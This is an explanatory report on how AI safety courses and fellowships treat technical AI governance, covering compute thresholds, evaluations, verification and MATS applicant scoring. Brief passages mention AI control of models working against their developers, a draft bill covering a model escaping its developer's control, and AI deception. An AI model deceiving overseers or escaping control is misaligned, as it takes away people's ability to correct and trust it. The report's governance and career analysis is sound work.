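The session also covered AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developers. BlueDot Impact decided that control was "a little out of place" there and that governance needed the time. For the June 2024 round, it moved control to a new session that also covered robustness against attacks and unlearning (removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model).

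The core readings in the revised version of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* take 80 minutes. They include *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, *We need a Science of Evals*, and the essay on technical work that governance students had read in their careers week. The optional readings include Shevlane's and Shavit's papers, a company's policy on scaling up its models safely, and an article that calls such policies "risk management done wrong".

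Compute and evaluations thus moved into the alignment course, but a single session could not cover them in depth. The older governance readings disappeared from the core list at the same time. In 2023, alignment students who took the governance week read Dafoe on why AI governance matters, Karnofsky on the deployment problem, and a piece on the levers available to policymakers. The week's question in BlueDot Impact's June 2024 course outline was how to measure and reduce the risks of deploying AI models. The new version introduced alignment students to the tools of governance but included much less discussion of who would use them and why.

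The new session reached more people than the old one, since cohorts could no longer choose an alternative. Judging from the attendance Jones gives for session six, about 75% of participants attended it in March 2024. BlueDot Impact published a testimonial in which a machine learning engineer called the technical governance discussions especially enjoyable. Two of the course's four least popular resources were compute readings from other sessions, an article on the chip company Nvidia (3.7 out of 5) and a paper on trends in computing power (3.9). Core readings averaged 4.35. Jones did not think these scores terrible, and they may reflect the particular readings more than the subject. BlueDot Impact dropped the Nvidia article.

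The risk of losing participants in a longer course helps explain why the courses stayed narrow. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants attended the last teaching session of the June round, down from 71% in March, and gives the added week as a possible reason. Adding a proper unit on hardware or writing standards would have meant removing something else or accepting that more people would drop out.

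### The courses since 2025

BlueDot Impact also revised its governance course, most recently in April 2025, according to its *Governance Course* page. By then there was far more law to teach. In August 2023, the core reading on regulation reported only that China and the European Union were close to passing rules and that some US senators were trying to. The revised course had a unit called "How AI is Governed Today", with 140 minutes of core reading on regulation around the world, including a report on the veto of a Californian AI safety bill.

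The governance course still covered compute, as one proposal among several. The core readings in the revised Unit 7, "Proposals to Govern AI", included *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which alignment students had read in 2024. They also included a piece on if-then commitments, which are promises to take particular safety measures if a model is found to have particular dangerous abilities. These commitments depend on the quality of the evaluations that trigger them.

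Meanwhile, BlueDot Impact replaced the alignment course with *Technical AI Safety* and dropped the session on technical governance. The new course has four central units, on training safer models, detecting danger, understanding what goes on inside AI systems and minimising harm. An introduction comes before them and a unit on next steps after. The course spends much more time on evaluations than the old one did. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, which shows the whole course menu, lists 100 minutes on evaluations and another hour on how one of four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) tests its models. For a student who studies one company, that makes 160 of the 680 minutes listed for the four central units, or nearly a quarter.

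This part of BlueDot Impact's 2025 course comes close to evaluations policy. According to one graduate's summary, it covered the gap between testing what a model can do and testing how dangerous it is, how the evaluation organisation METR approaches independent testing, and Anthropic's rules for scaling up its models. These topics all concern what developers and independent testers do, and no unit covers what a law should require of a test or what a regulator should do with a bad result. The same graduate, who describes an engineering-oriented view of safety, came away most interested in treating deception by AI systems as a problem of detection "rather than purely a policy question", though that interest may well have existed before the course.

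The technical course still covers some wider questions about society when it discusses harm. The graduate studied gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control little by little because each decision to hand a task to AI makes sense on its own, and worked out the steps by which it could happen. Another graduate, a software engineer, wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the course had provided "a working map" of unfamiliar parts of the field, including alignment research, threat models and evaluations.

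Alignment students had core reading on compute governance in both 2023 and 2024, but the new course has no unit on it, so students who want to work on it have to learn about it elsewhere. The final unit, on next steps, lists technical and policy fellowships separately.

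## What is technical governance, and why does it fit neither track neatly?

The 2022 essay that governance students read in their careers week was about technical work that mainly helps laws, standards and international agreements succeed. It began with a common misconception. People who wanted to improve the course of AI often thought their only options were technical research on alignment and governance work that involved no technical skill.

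### The list from 2022

Much of the essay concerned enforcement. A government that limits large training runs has to be able to catch anyone who breaks the limit, and the tools for this mostly didn't exist. Hardware engineers might design chips that count their own computations, or devices on a data centre's network that recognise a large training run. Programmers might search satellite images for secret data centres. People who understand heat and electromagnetism might find hidden chips by their emissions. These tools would have to work even when someone is trying to defeat them. They would also have to be cheap and protect the inspected company's secrets, or governments and companies would probably reject them.

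The author listed several other kinds of work. Information security would stop thieves from taking a model, which would also give companies one less reason to rush its release. Forecasters could estimate how much computing power a dangerous model would need, which would help legislators decide where to set a threshold. Standards writers could turn a good safety method into precise instructions that a regulation could refer to, so that the method didn't go unused. The list also included advising policymakers, and managing or funding other people who did this work.

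One expert involved in technical governance estimated that the equivalent of 8 to 15 people worked on it full-time with a focus on very large-scale risks. The expert warned newcomers that they would need a lot of initiative, because most of the work did not yet have streamlined career pipelines. The suggested first steps included an introductory course in engineering or information security, which for a student finishing the governance course in 2023 meant taking another course in a different subject.

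The original 2022 essay had little or nothing about evaluations, which are now one of the two areas that come up most often under the heading of technical governance. The author added them in an update, along with AI control and some other topics.

Engineers who lack political advice can also get this work wrong. A commenter on the essay cited an account of the negotiations over the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear test explosions. In that account, the engineers who designed the treaty's monitoring system aimed for more certainty than the governments needed, which delayed the talks and helped opponents argue that the treaty's guarantees were too weak.

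### A definition and a catalogue

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical governance as technical analysis and tools that support governance. In the paper, "technical" refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "governance" refers to the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

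They describe three ways such work helps. It can show where a rule is needed, for example by tracking progress in AI video and predicting a rise in convincing fakes. It can help policymakers choose between rules, such as registration and disclosure, whose effectiveness may depend on technical details. It can also make new rules possible. For example, better methods for testing a model without seeing its inner workings would let outside auditors check more of what a company claims.

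The catalogue sorts open problems by capacity (what a regulator or other outsider needs to be able to do) and by target (the part of an AI system concerned). The four targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The table gives an example of each capacity for two of the targets.

| Capacity | Meaning | Example for compute | Example for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating systems and their wider effects | Working out which chips matter for training AI | Designing reliable evaluations |
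| Access | Letting outsiders study systems at an acceptable cost to privacy | Providing computing power | Giving third parties access to models |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Confirming where chips are and what they are computing | Confirming a model's properties |
| Security | Protecting systems from theft, misuse and tampering | Building chips that resist tampering | Preventing theft of a model |
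| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into procedures or standards | All targets together: translating a policy goal into a requirement | – |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Tracking how AI and its effects develop | All targets together: mapping the supply chain | – |

The researchers don't consider the list complete, and they take no position on whether governments should use any particular tool. Some of the goals conflict. Giving many outsiders access to a model makes it harder to secure, and hardware that lets a regulator monitor a large AI developer could also let a government monitor people who use the same chips for ordinary purposes. They also note that many governance problems, such as deciding which countries take part in international decisions about AI, have mainly non-technical solutions.

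To help readers find suitable problems, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues match sections of the catalogue to seven backgrounds. People trained in machine-learning theory get 24 sections, cryptographers 17 and hardware engineers 11. This is one reason technical governance doesn't fit neatly in the alignment track, which has plenty to offer machine-learning theorists but doesn't cover cryptography or hardware. The catalogue is for technical researchers, so the seven backgrounds don't include law or policy. The problem of translating governance goals into regulatory requirements is matched only to people in applied machine learning, who would presumably need a lawyer's help.

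### Enforcing a training-compute threshold

Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume that they average 30% of their top speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

Whether the training run has any legal consequences depends on where the company does business. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two European compute thresholds, a lower one for basic duties such as documentation and a higher one for safety duties. California, New York and Illinois all set theirs at 10^26 operations, according to *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a summary for companies by the accounting firm KPMG.

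| Threshold | What it triggers | When the example run would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Basic duties in the European Union | After about 9 hours |
| 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk in the European Union | On day 39 |
| 10^26 | Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | After about 386 days |

The company would therefore have to notify the European Commission, but the run would reach only about a quarter of the American threshold.

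The figure of 10^15 operations a second is a matter for a chip engineer, because a chip can usually do more operations a second on numbers stored in a less precise format. California's definition of a frontier model counts "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning precision, so a developer that switched formats could change its total without training a more capable model. The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

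In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain level of performance. Nvidia soon had a chip for Chinese customers, the A800, with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to comply, according to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*. The A800 could still do complex AI work, and it sold well in China until the government revised the rules a year later. The politicians agreed on the goal, but Nvidia's engineers understood the rule better than the people who wrote it.

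Estimating the 30% utilisation takes a machine-learning researcher, who would know how efficiently a particular kind of training uses its chips. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could calculate the maximum, 8.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed. That is below the American threshold, but the run would cross the European one at any utilisation above about 12%, so the inspector would need evidence of what the chips were doing to tell whether it had.

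A researcher would also have to help decide which computing counts. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and error against a score) or other material modification. A company with 30,000 of the same chips would use about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days and stay under the threshold. Another 30 days of reinforcement learning at the same speed would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26, and the model would be covered. The definition doesn't mention computing used to generate artificial training data with another model. Someone who knows how developers build models would have to notice that gap, and a lawyer would have to argue about whether the existing wording covers it.

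Other questions are purely legal. California's law applies to a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, so a regulator may need to prove intent. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In the European Union, a lawyer would handle the notification and any argument that the model was an exception.

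All of these steps assume the company's figures are true. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared American, European and Chinese policy documents with the technical tools then available. They concluded that developers could follow the reporting rules, but that the rules would be hard to enforce because there was no method for verifying whether a large model was being trained. One proposal was to use chips that limit or report the number of computations they perform.

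Another approach relies on cloud companies and data-centre operators, which already collect some data on how customers use their machines. The catalogue listed as an open problem whether that data could reliably distinguish a large training run from other work without exposing the customer's secrets. A customer could try to hide a run by adding noise to its chip use or splitting the run between several accounts or providers. It might also train across distant sites, and researchers would need to know how much less efficient that is before they could estimate how much hidden training to expect.

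California's legislators seem to have anticipated some of this. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers, and whether developers could tell before training that it covers them. The officials who write these recommendations will need to understand the statute, the chips and the training methods, or have colleagues who do.

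### Keeping a threshold up to date

A threshold also needs updating. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which estimates the computing used for notable models, listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months and noted that experts and European governments had asked for a change. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. This again requires someone who can measure those improvements.

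There is a similar argument in the United States, where David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could impose costs on smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27, about 40 times the size of the example run. If that is right, Epoch AI's count of three models above 10^26 was probably too low or is already outdated. Legislators who rely on outside estimates may not know how many companies their law covers.

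Raising the threshold would not solve everything, because small models can also be powerful. A draft of New York's law covered models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. CSIS links this wording to the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a distilled model from China. Legislators later removed the wording. CSIS observed that developers might find another way to make small models powerful, and a law that named distillation would not cover those models.

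### Rules that depend on a test result

A rule can also take effect when a model performs dangerously well on an evaluation, regardless of the model's size. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the leading companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping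 its developer's control.

An evaluation might produce a score for how well a model helps a beginner with laboratory work. To turn that score into a risk of 50 deaths, someone has to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon, what else would stop them and how much the model's help would matter. A machine-learning researcher can design the test and the conditions that reveal what the model can do, but those estimates require a specialist in biological weapons. A security engineer would have to give the evaluators access to the model without making it easier to steal.

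A lawyer would then have to define "imminent" and decide when an assessment is complete, since an evaluator could put off the 72-hour deadline by running more tests. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but that condition alone would not stop a company from choosing a more lenient evaluator the following year. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

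Existing laws leave more to the companies. California requires large developers to publish how they set their own capability thresholds and what they do when a model crosses one, and to summarise the results for each new model. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own plan or misleads the public about it, but a company with weak tests could still follow its plan. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. KPMG describes this as an audit of compliance with the framework requirements, so a company could presumably pass with weak tests.

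In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Reuel, Soder and colleagues noted in 2024 that many kinds of risk had no evaluations, and that researchers often could not be sure the existing ones measured what they were supposed to. Lawyers can enforce the duty to use the best available test, but they need researchers to judge whether that test is any good.

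### Is the category too broad?

Governments could in principle require companies to use any alignment method that works, so nearly all alignment research might count as support for governance. A guide that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2025 for technical people interested in policy acknowledged this, but left out most alignment research to focus on work that technical people tend to overlook when they pay little attention to policy. That choice is sensible for careers advice, but it doesn't define the boundary between alignment and governance.

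Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues tried to distinguish technical governance from other technical work by its purpose. They exclude work that directly improves the safety or performance of AI systems, except where it supports governance. Yet their catalogue includes unlearning, the detection of attacks on models and models that resist harmful modification. BlueDot Impact's June 2024 alignment course covered unlearning and robustness outside its session on technical governance. The same experiment could count as alignment or technical governance, depending on why someone ran it.

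A better argument for the distinction is that governance often involves checking the work of someone who may be hiding something, which changes the technical problem. A developer can search its own training data, but a regulator without access has to infer the contents from the model's behaviour, using methods that are easy to defeat. An inspector also has to consider whether someone has altered the computing logs, which the developer itself can trust. A company's internal test only has to be informative, but if a bad result can block a release, the test also has to work when the company has trained its model to pass.

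This argument is convincing for compute governance, since an alignment researcher rarely needs to know where a chip is. It works less well for evaluations, where the same test can guide a developer's research and inform a regulator, and hardly at all for forecasting. Still, the argument suggests what students miss by studying only one of the two subjects. The alignment course had little reason to treat the developer as an opponent. The governance course had students think about how companies and countries might cheat, but not build anything that could detect it.

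### How many people do this work?

The category is so broad that it is hard to say whether the 8 to 15 people estimated in 2022 have become 50 or 500. Nobody seems to have repeated the estimate with the same definition. It covered only people focused on very large-scale risks, and the accompanying list barely included evaluations. Counting evaluators at organisations such as METR, testing teams at AI companies and government testers would almost certainly give a much higher number, but some of the increase would come from the broader definition.

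The 2024 catalogue has 33 authors, more than twice the upper end of the earlier estimate. This is a poor measure of the field's size, because many of them, including university professors and company researchers, mainly do other work. It does show that by then a good number of technical people were willing to co-write work on the subject.

Claims of a shortage are much more common than attempts to measure it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues argued that governments lack the technical staff to set priorities, turn them into workable rules and check compliance. They also warned that badly designed rules could burden researchers and favour large companies, which can afford to comply. The 2025 guide gives a second-hand example of officials lacking technical knowledge. An influential policymaker had only recently learned that modifying a trained model takes a small fraction of the computing needed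 to train it. This moved the policymaker towards restricting the release of some models whose weights anyone can download.

80,000 Hours says there are far more open roles than qualified people to fill them. It says a bachelor's degree in computer science may be enough for many jobs in Washington, where the ability to explain technical ideas often matters more than research skill. It acknowledges that these jobs pay much less than industry and that the gap grows with seniority, so pay may explain part of the shortage.

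MATS Research describes a different problem, based on interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. The interviews were mostly about technical safety and only occasionally covered governance. For governance roles, the main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch or how officials made rules. The interviews also suggested that organisations turn away promising junior people because they have too few senior staff to supervise them. If this holds for technical governance too, the many open roles 80,000 Hours describes may not help recent graduates much.

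These claims come from closely connected sources. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, also supports MATS, and commissioned the 2025 guide under its old name, Open Philanthropy. All three publications are partly meant to attract or prepare people for such careers. They may still be right, and the 2024 academic paper reached a similar conclusion from policy documents, but their agreement shouldn't count as three independent findings.

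The European rules are some indirect evidence that legislators and companies expect a shortage. The AI Act's code of practice commits companies to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, but CSIS notes that they can skip it if they can't find adequate experts. A shortage of evaluators would therefore weaken the rule as well as delay it. Demand is also likely to grow, because the Illinois audits are due to start in 2028 and American companies have promised to hire outside auditors sooner.

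People who already have the skills move between the institutions that need them. Two GovAI researchers contributed to *Trust but Verify*, the 2026 report on California's law, and five of its 13 writers have since changed jobs. One joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' risk assessments under the law, another went to Anthropic, and two went to Coefficient Giving. The report concluded that California needed to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, but some of the people best qualified to help now work for a company or a funder.

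Courses teach only part of what these jobs require. According to MATS Research, policy staff learn much of what they need to know, such as when to raise an issue or how to work with political opponents, by working alongside people in government rather than from reading alone. The courses didn't teach hardware skills either. A graduate of either track who wanted to work in technical governance would therefore need a placement that taught the skills their track left out.

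## How do fellowships divide their places, and where does technical governance go?

To find such a placement, a graduate first needs someone willing to supervise it. For its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS chose mentors, gave each a number of places, and let them pick fellows to suit their projects. Under this system, a subject with no mentors has no places, however many people want to work on it. The staff had 63 fellows and estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so they worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research would unintentionally steer the field.

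Several fellowships now have mentors for technical governance, but they put them in different parts of their programmes.

### ERA: a stream of its own

ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, gives technical governance its own stream. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the ten-week programme starting in January 2027 will have about 30 to 35 fellows in three streams: Technical AI Safety, AI Governance and Technical AI Governance. A stream usually has 8 to 12 fellows, depending on the quality of the applicants.

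This arrangement is recent. ERA has run since 2021, and its early cohorts worked on nuclear war, biosecurity and climate change as well as AI. When ERA (2024) narrowed the fellowship to AI, it sorted its suggested projects by type of danger: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risk and rogue AI systems. These categories came from a report by the Center for AI Safety, and each could include both technical and governance work. A chip engineer and a treaty expert, for example, could both have proposed projects on the AI race. That spring, ERA invited research on "technical and/or governance measures" within a single programme.

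By April 2025, ERA was taking applications in its current three areas, which it called "our three streams" in a job listing for that summer. The technical governance stream therefore began between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. ERA seems to have gone straight from no formal streams to three, without first having only technical safety and governance. A former research manager for AI governance commented on the 2024 announcement, so some staff had already specialised before the streams began.

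In its call for the 2027 programme, ERA argued that relatively little effort had gone into developing researchers who can work across technical and policy questions. The table shows how ERA's *About the Fellowship* divides the work, including evaluations.

| Stream | Main subjects | Work related to evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI Safety | Interpretability, robustness, alignment, control | Measuring and eliciting dangerous capabilities |
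| AI Governance | Regulatory design, corporate governance, international coordination | Frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' plans for handling dangerous capabilities |
| Technical AI Governance | Compute governance, monitoring, verification using hardware | Auditing and technical standards |

Compute governance clearly belongs to one stream, but evaluations policy is spread across all three. Someone who wanted to work out what a regulator should do with a bad test result could apply to study testing, auditing or rule-making, and would need some knowledge of each. Verification is divided less neatly than the table suggests, because the governance stream's interests also include policy options for a "security & verification backbone".

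ERA assesses applicants in much the same way across its streams. All applicants answer short essay questions, which take about two hours, and ERA interviews roughly the top 20%. It looks above all for people who explain their reasoning openly and admit what they don't know, and its only formal requirement is that fellows be at least 18. It matches fellows with mentors after admitting them. The streams therefore mainly determine what fellows work on and how many places each subject gets.

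### MATS: a separate track for one summer

MATS began with alignment. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of its fellows' presentations featured interpretability. Staff told applicants that the ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level and knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course. MATS planned to start supporting governance mentors in later cohorts.

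Governance mentors arrived soon afterwards. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to the summer 2024 cohort found it helpful to read about adversarial robustness and cloud compute governance before the interviews. By January 2025, MATS had a governance track, and three of its mentors worked mainly on technical governance, according to MATS's *AI Governance & Strategy*.

Janet Egan, of the Washington think tank CNAS, offered a project on using hardware data to measure the computing power used in training, so that governments could apply thresholds uniformly. Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, offered projects on verifying international agreements and on the technical criteria for an "off-switch".

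Timothy Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, wanted fellows to study how to catch developers who split up a training run to stay under a reporting threshold. Cloud providers might report every job above a certain computing speed, so that someone could add up the stages of a model trained with several providers. If the parts ran at the same time at different sites, a limit on the speed of connections between the sites might make the scheme too expensive.

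These mentors looked for different applicants than other mentors in the same track did. Thiergart asked for a strong background in computer science, electrical engineering or physics, and treated policy experience as a bonus. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast how AI will develop, asked for strong reasoning and writing, and said a technical background was one of several that might help.

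MATS made technical governance a separate track for summer 2026. The other four tracks are Empirical, Theory, Policy and Strategy, and Compute Infrastructure, according to the copy of the programme page in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*.

The separate track lasted for one cohort. For autumn 2026, MATS had seven tracks, only one of them for governance. In this Policy and Governance track, MATS listed one stream on compute governance, including data-centre inspections and export controls, one on verifying that people use computing power in line with policy, and one on AI auditing and evaluation standards. An earlier version of the list, in MATS's *Policy and Governance*, included an "engineering-heavy" stream on safe AI agents, with projects on rules for overseeing them that drew on law and game theory.

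MATS doesn't seem to have explained the merger. Its call that spring for autumn applications instead promoted the new tracks for biosecurity and for people founding organisations.

MATS keeps the single track for the cohort that starts in January 2027 and describes it as including "the technical systems that make governance enforceable". Three of its 12 streams also appear under Strategy and Forecasting. A fourth, led by Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman, also appears under Systems Security, which covers protecting the hardware and software that AI runs on. None appears under Empirical, the track for experimental safety research, which has more than 30 streams.

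### Fellowships that divide people differently

GovAI divides its fellowship by the kind of work fellows want to do. Research Track fellows study a topic of their choice, while Applied Track fellows take on projects that GovAI or a partner organisation proposes and that fall outside traditional research (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*). GovAI lists technical governance as one of nine areas of expertise for its staff and affiliates, alongside subjects such as AI economics and US-China relations.

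GovAI lists computer science and auditing among the relevant backgrounds for its Research Track. But it expects the most promising candidates to have graduate study, research experience or professional experience in policy or a related area. It selects mainly for reasoning, clear writing and judgement about which research is feasible, so an engineer who builds good verification tools but writes poorly would probably struggle to get in.

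Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, covers technical safety, governance and policy, technical governance, and the overlap of AI and biology. It used to select fellows first and find them mentors later, but since Pivotal's *Applications open* (2025), people have applied directly to one or more mentors. The subject names help applicants find a suitable project, but mentors decide what skills their projects need. According to Pivotal, the summer 2026 cohort had room for about 25 people.

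MIRI ran a fellowship only for technical governance. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered $1,200 a week for eight weeks of mostly remote work and gave finding people to hire as one of the main goals. MIRI wanted applicants who could work alone on topics that "merge considerations from the technical and political worlds".

Their sample projects covered both technical and policy questions. One was to identify which hardware signals best distinguish AI training from other heavy computing when someone is trying to disguise the training. Others concerned the US president's legal power to halt AI development and the history of arms-control negotiations. MIRI's idea of technical governance therefore includes more than technical tools, but its purpose is narrower than ERA's, since much of the list concerns an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI.

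The fellowship ran in summer 2026, and MIRI doesn't currently plan another in the near future. MIRI has instead published its reading lists in *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*.

### How MATS scored applicants in summer 2026

The name of a stream matters more when applicants to different tracks take different tests, as they did at MATS. A set of analyses of the summer 2026 selection shows how those tests differed.

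About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places. They chose one or more tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest against a rubric. Finally, applicants chose particular streams, and mentors ranked the people they wanted.

MATS scored applicants to the Empirical track with this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

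Relevance was 1 for experience directly related to the applicant's chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, or 17.5% of the total. Software engineering made up 30% of the technical execution score and mathematics 20%.

Suppose MATS rates each skill from 0 to 1, and a hardware engineer gets 0.9 for research in a distant subject, 0.2 for machine-learning engineering, 0.6 for software, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.8 for soft skills, for a total of 0.54. A machine-learning student with weaker but directly relevant research (0.6), and 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 for the other skills in the same order, gets 0.68. This scoring makes sense for choosing people to run experiments on language models, but it would be a poor way to find someone to design a tamper-resistant chip.

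Applicants to Technical Governance didn't face this formula. According to MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, MATS assessed them at this stage with the same kind of rubric as Policy and Strategy applicants, which scored analytical communication instead of technical execution. MATS also rated how relevant their research was to policy and to technical work. The hardware engineer would no longer lose points for lacking machine-learning experience, but the rubric had no score for engineering ability.

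### Who applied to the governance tracks

In total, 584 people chose at least one of the two governance tracks. Of these, 445 chose Policy and Strategy and 373 chose Technical Governance, so 445 + 373 − 584 = 234 chose both. The same subtraction gives the number of people in each group who were ranked by at least one stream.

| Tracks chosen | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream | Share ranked |
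|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and Strategy only | 211 | 14 | 6.6% |
| Technical Governance only | 139 | 9 | 6.5% |
| Both | 234 | 16 | 6.8% |
| Total | 584 | 39 | 6.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the people who chose Technical Governance also chose Policy and Strategy. They were about as likely to be ranked by a mentor as people who chose only one track. Sorting applicants by track doesn't seem to have penalised those who chose both, though few people were ranked and a ranking didn't guarantee an offer. Choosing both tracks is also weak evidence of having both kinds of skill, because ticking a second box takes little effort.

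The figures don't show how many of these 584 people also applied to Empirical, which matters more for the divide between alignment and governance. MATS allowed people to apply to both, and the table includes rankings from any stream, so some of the 39 may have interested mentors who ran experiments on models.

The MATS (2026) analysis needs some care as a source. It has no named author and is hosted on a separate website from MATS's own. Its front page, dated 10 May 2026, describes five cohorts of application data, including mentors' evaluations, so it almost certainly came from someone with access to MATS's internal records. A note that a problem had been "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI assistant did much of the work. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* records a software fault that had emptied the column showing whom the streams ranked, which was fixed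 before the main analysis.

The numbers in the tables are probably sound, but the commentary sometimes contradicts them and its conclusions are less reliable. The introduction to the governance analysis gives about 250 Technical Governance applicants, while the results and the sample description both give 373. The figure of 373 is more likely to be correct because it appears repeatedly alongside other exact counts. If 250 were right, only 111 people would have chosen both tracks, but 139 would still have chosen Technical Governance alone. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, the commentary says mentors working on AI control strongly disfavoured mathematical skill, but the table shows a slight preference for it.

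### Did the tests pick the right people?

One way to check a score is to pair an applicant whom mentors ranked with one they didn't, and see how often the ranked applicant scored higher. This happened in 75% of pairs for the Technical Governance score and 71% for the Policy and Strategy score, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because so few applicants were ranked, the true figures could be as low as 65% and 58%.

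The equivalent figure for the Empirical score was 82%, but it fell to 68% among people who reached the final stage. The 82% is too high because the score determined who reached that stage, and mentors couldn't rank people they never saw. The governance figures may be too high for the same reason.

Analytical communication, the criterion that replaced technical execution, was less useful by itself (66%) than research skills (79%). Mentors ranked none of the 91 governance applicants with low research ratings. A writing test that 82 people took was barely better than guessing (53%). These results suggest that research ability mattered most and that writing, at least as MATS measured it, was less informative to mentors.

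Across three cohorts, results on the technical side's coding test helped predict who got into MATS but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. The test may still be useful, because mentors could only rate the people who got in, and most of those had presumably done well on it. But the evidence that it picks better fellows is weak, and it is one of the main obstacles for someone from a policy background who wants to do technical work.

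MATS has since changed its tests again. For the January 2027 cohort, everyone takes a 20-minute reasoning test when they first apply. Only Empirical applicants then have to take central assessments of research taste and technical implementation, and the coding part takes three to five hours. Everyone else goes straight to choosing streams, where mentors set their own questions and tests, so whether a hardware engineer can demonstrate an engineering skill now depends on the mentor. SPAR, a mentorship programme that MATS recommends to people who need research experience, also leaves the criteria to mentors. It tells applicants that mentors usually look for coding and machine learning skills for technical projects and good writing for policy projects.

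The initial sorting of applicants was not always final. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, a substantial minority of those who reached the last stage in summer 2026 were ranked by streams they hadn't initially chosen. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 joined their first-choice stream, and 18 joined a stream that wasn't on their preference list, often because they hadn't submitted one.

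### Did compute governance and evaluations policy lack a place?

In 2022 and 2023, both subjects appeared in introductory reading, mostly in the governance course. Funded placements were much harder to find. MATS was still planning its support for governance mentors at the end of 2023, and ERA didn't have a technical governance stream until at least a year later. If 8 to 15 people were doing such work in 2022, as estimated, there were also few possible mentors.

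An ambitious applicant could probably have found a funded placement in technical governance. ERA had staff for AI governance before 2024, and a general governance fellowship might well have accepted a project on chips. But without a dedicated stream, the applicant would have had to come up with the project and find a suitable supervisor themselves. The claim that technical governance lacked a place is therefore largely right for funded placements in those years.

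The division between alignment and governance is a less convincing explanation for that lack. MATS concentrated on alignment and had little governance of any kind, rather than splitting its fellows between the two. ERA treated AI safety and governance as one subject among several. Both programmes could have supported technical governance without reorganising if they had found the mentors. The split courses may have contributed by producing few people who wanted such placements, but the shortage of mentors is enough to explain most of the lack.

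At least two large fellowships now have places for compute governance. ERA's stream has up to a dozen fellows, and MATS has funded mentors for compute and verification in several cohorts. Naci, a MATS alumnus with a master's degree in physics, researched AI hardware and supply chains with mentors at SPAR and then MATS. Naci now works on ways to verify how people develop and use AI, according to an archived MATS page. One career doesn't show how easy that route is, but it would have been hard to follow in 2022.

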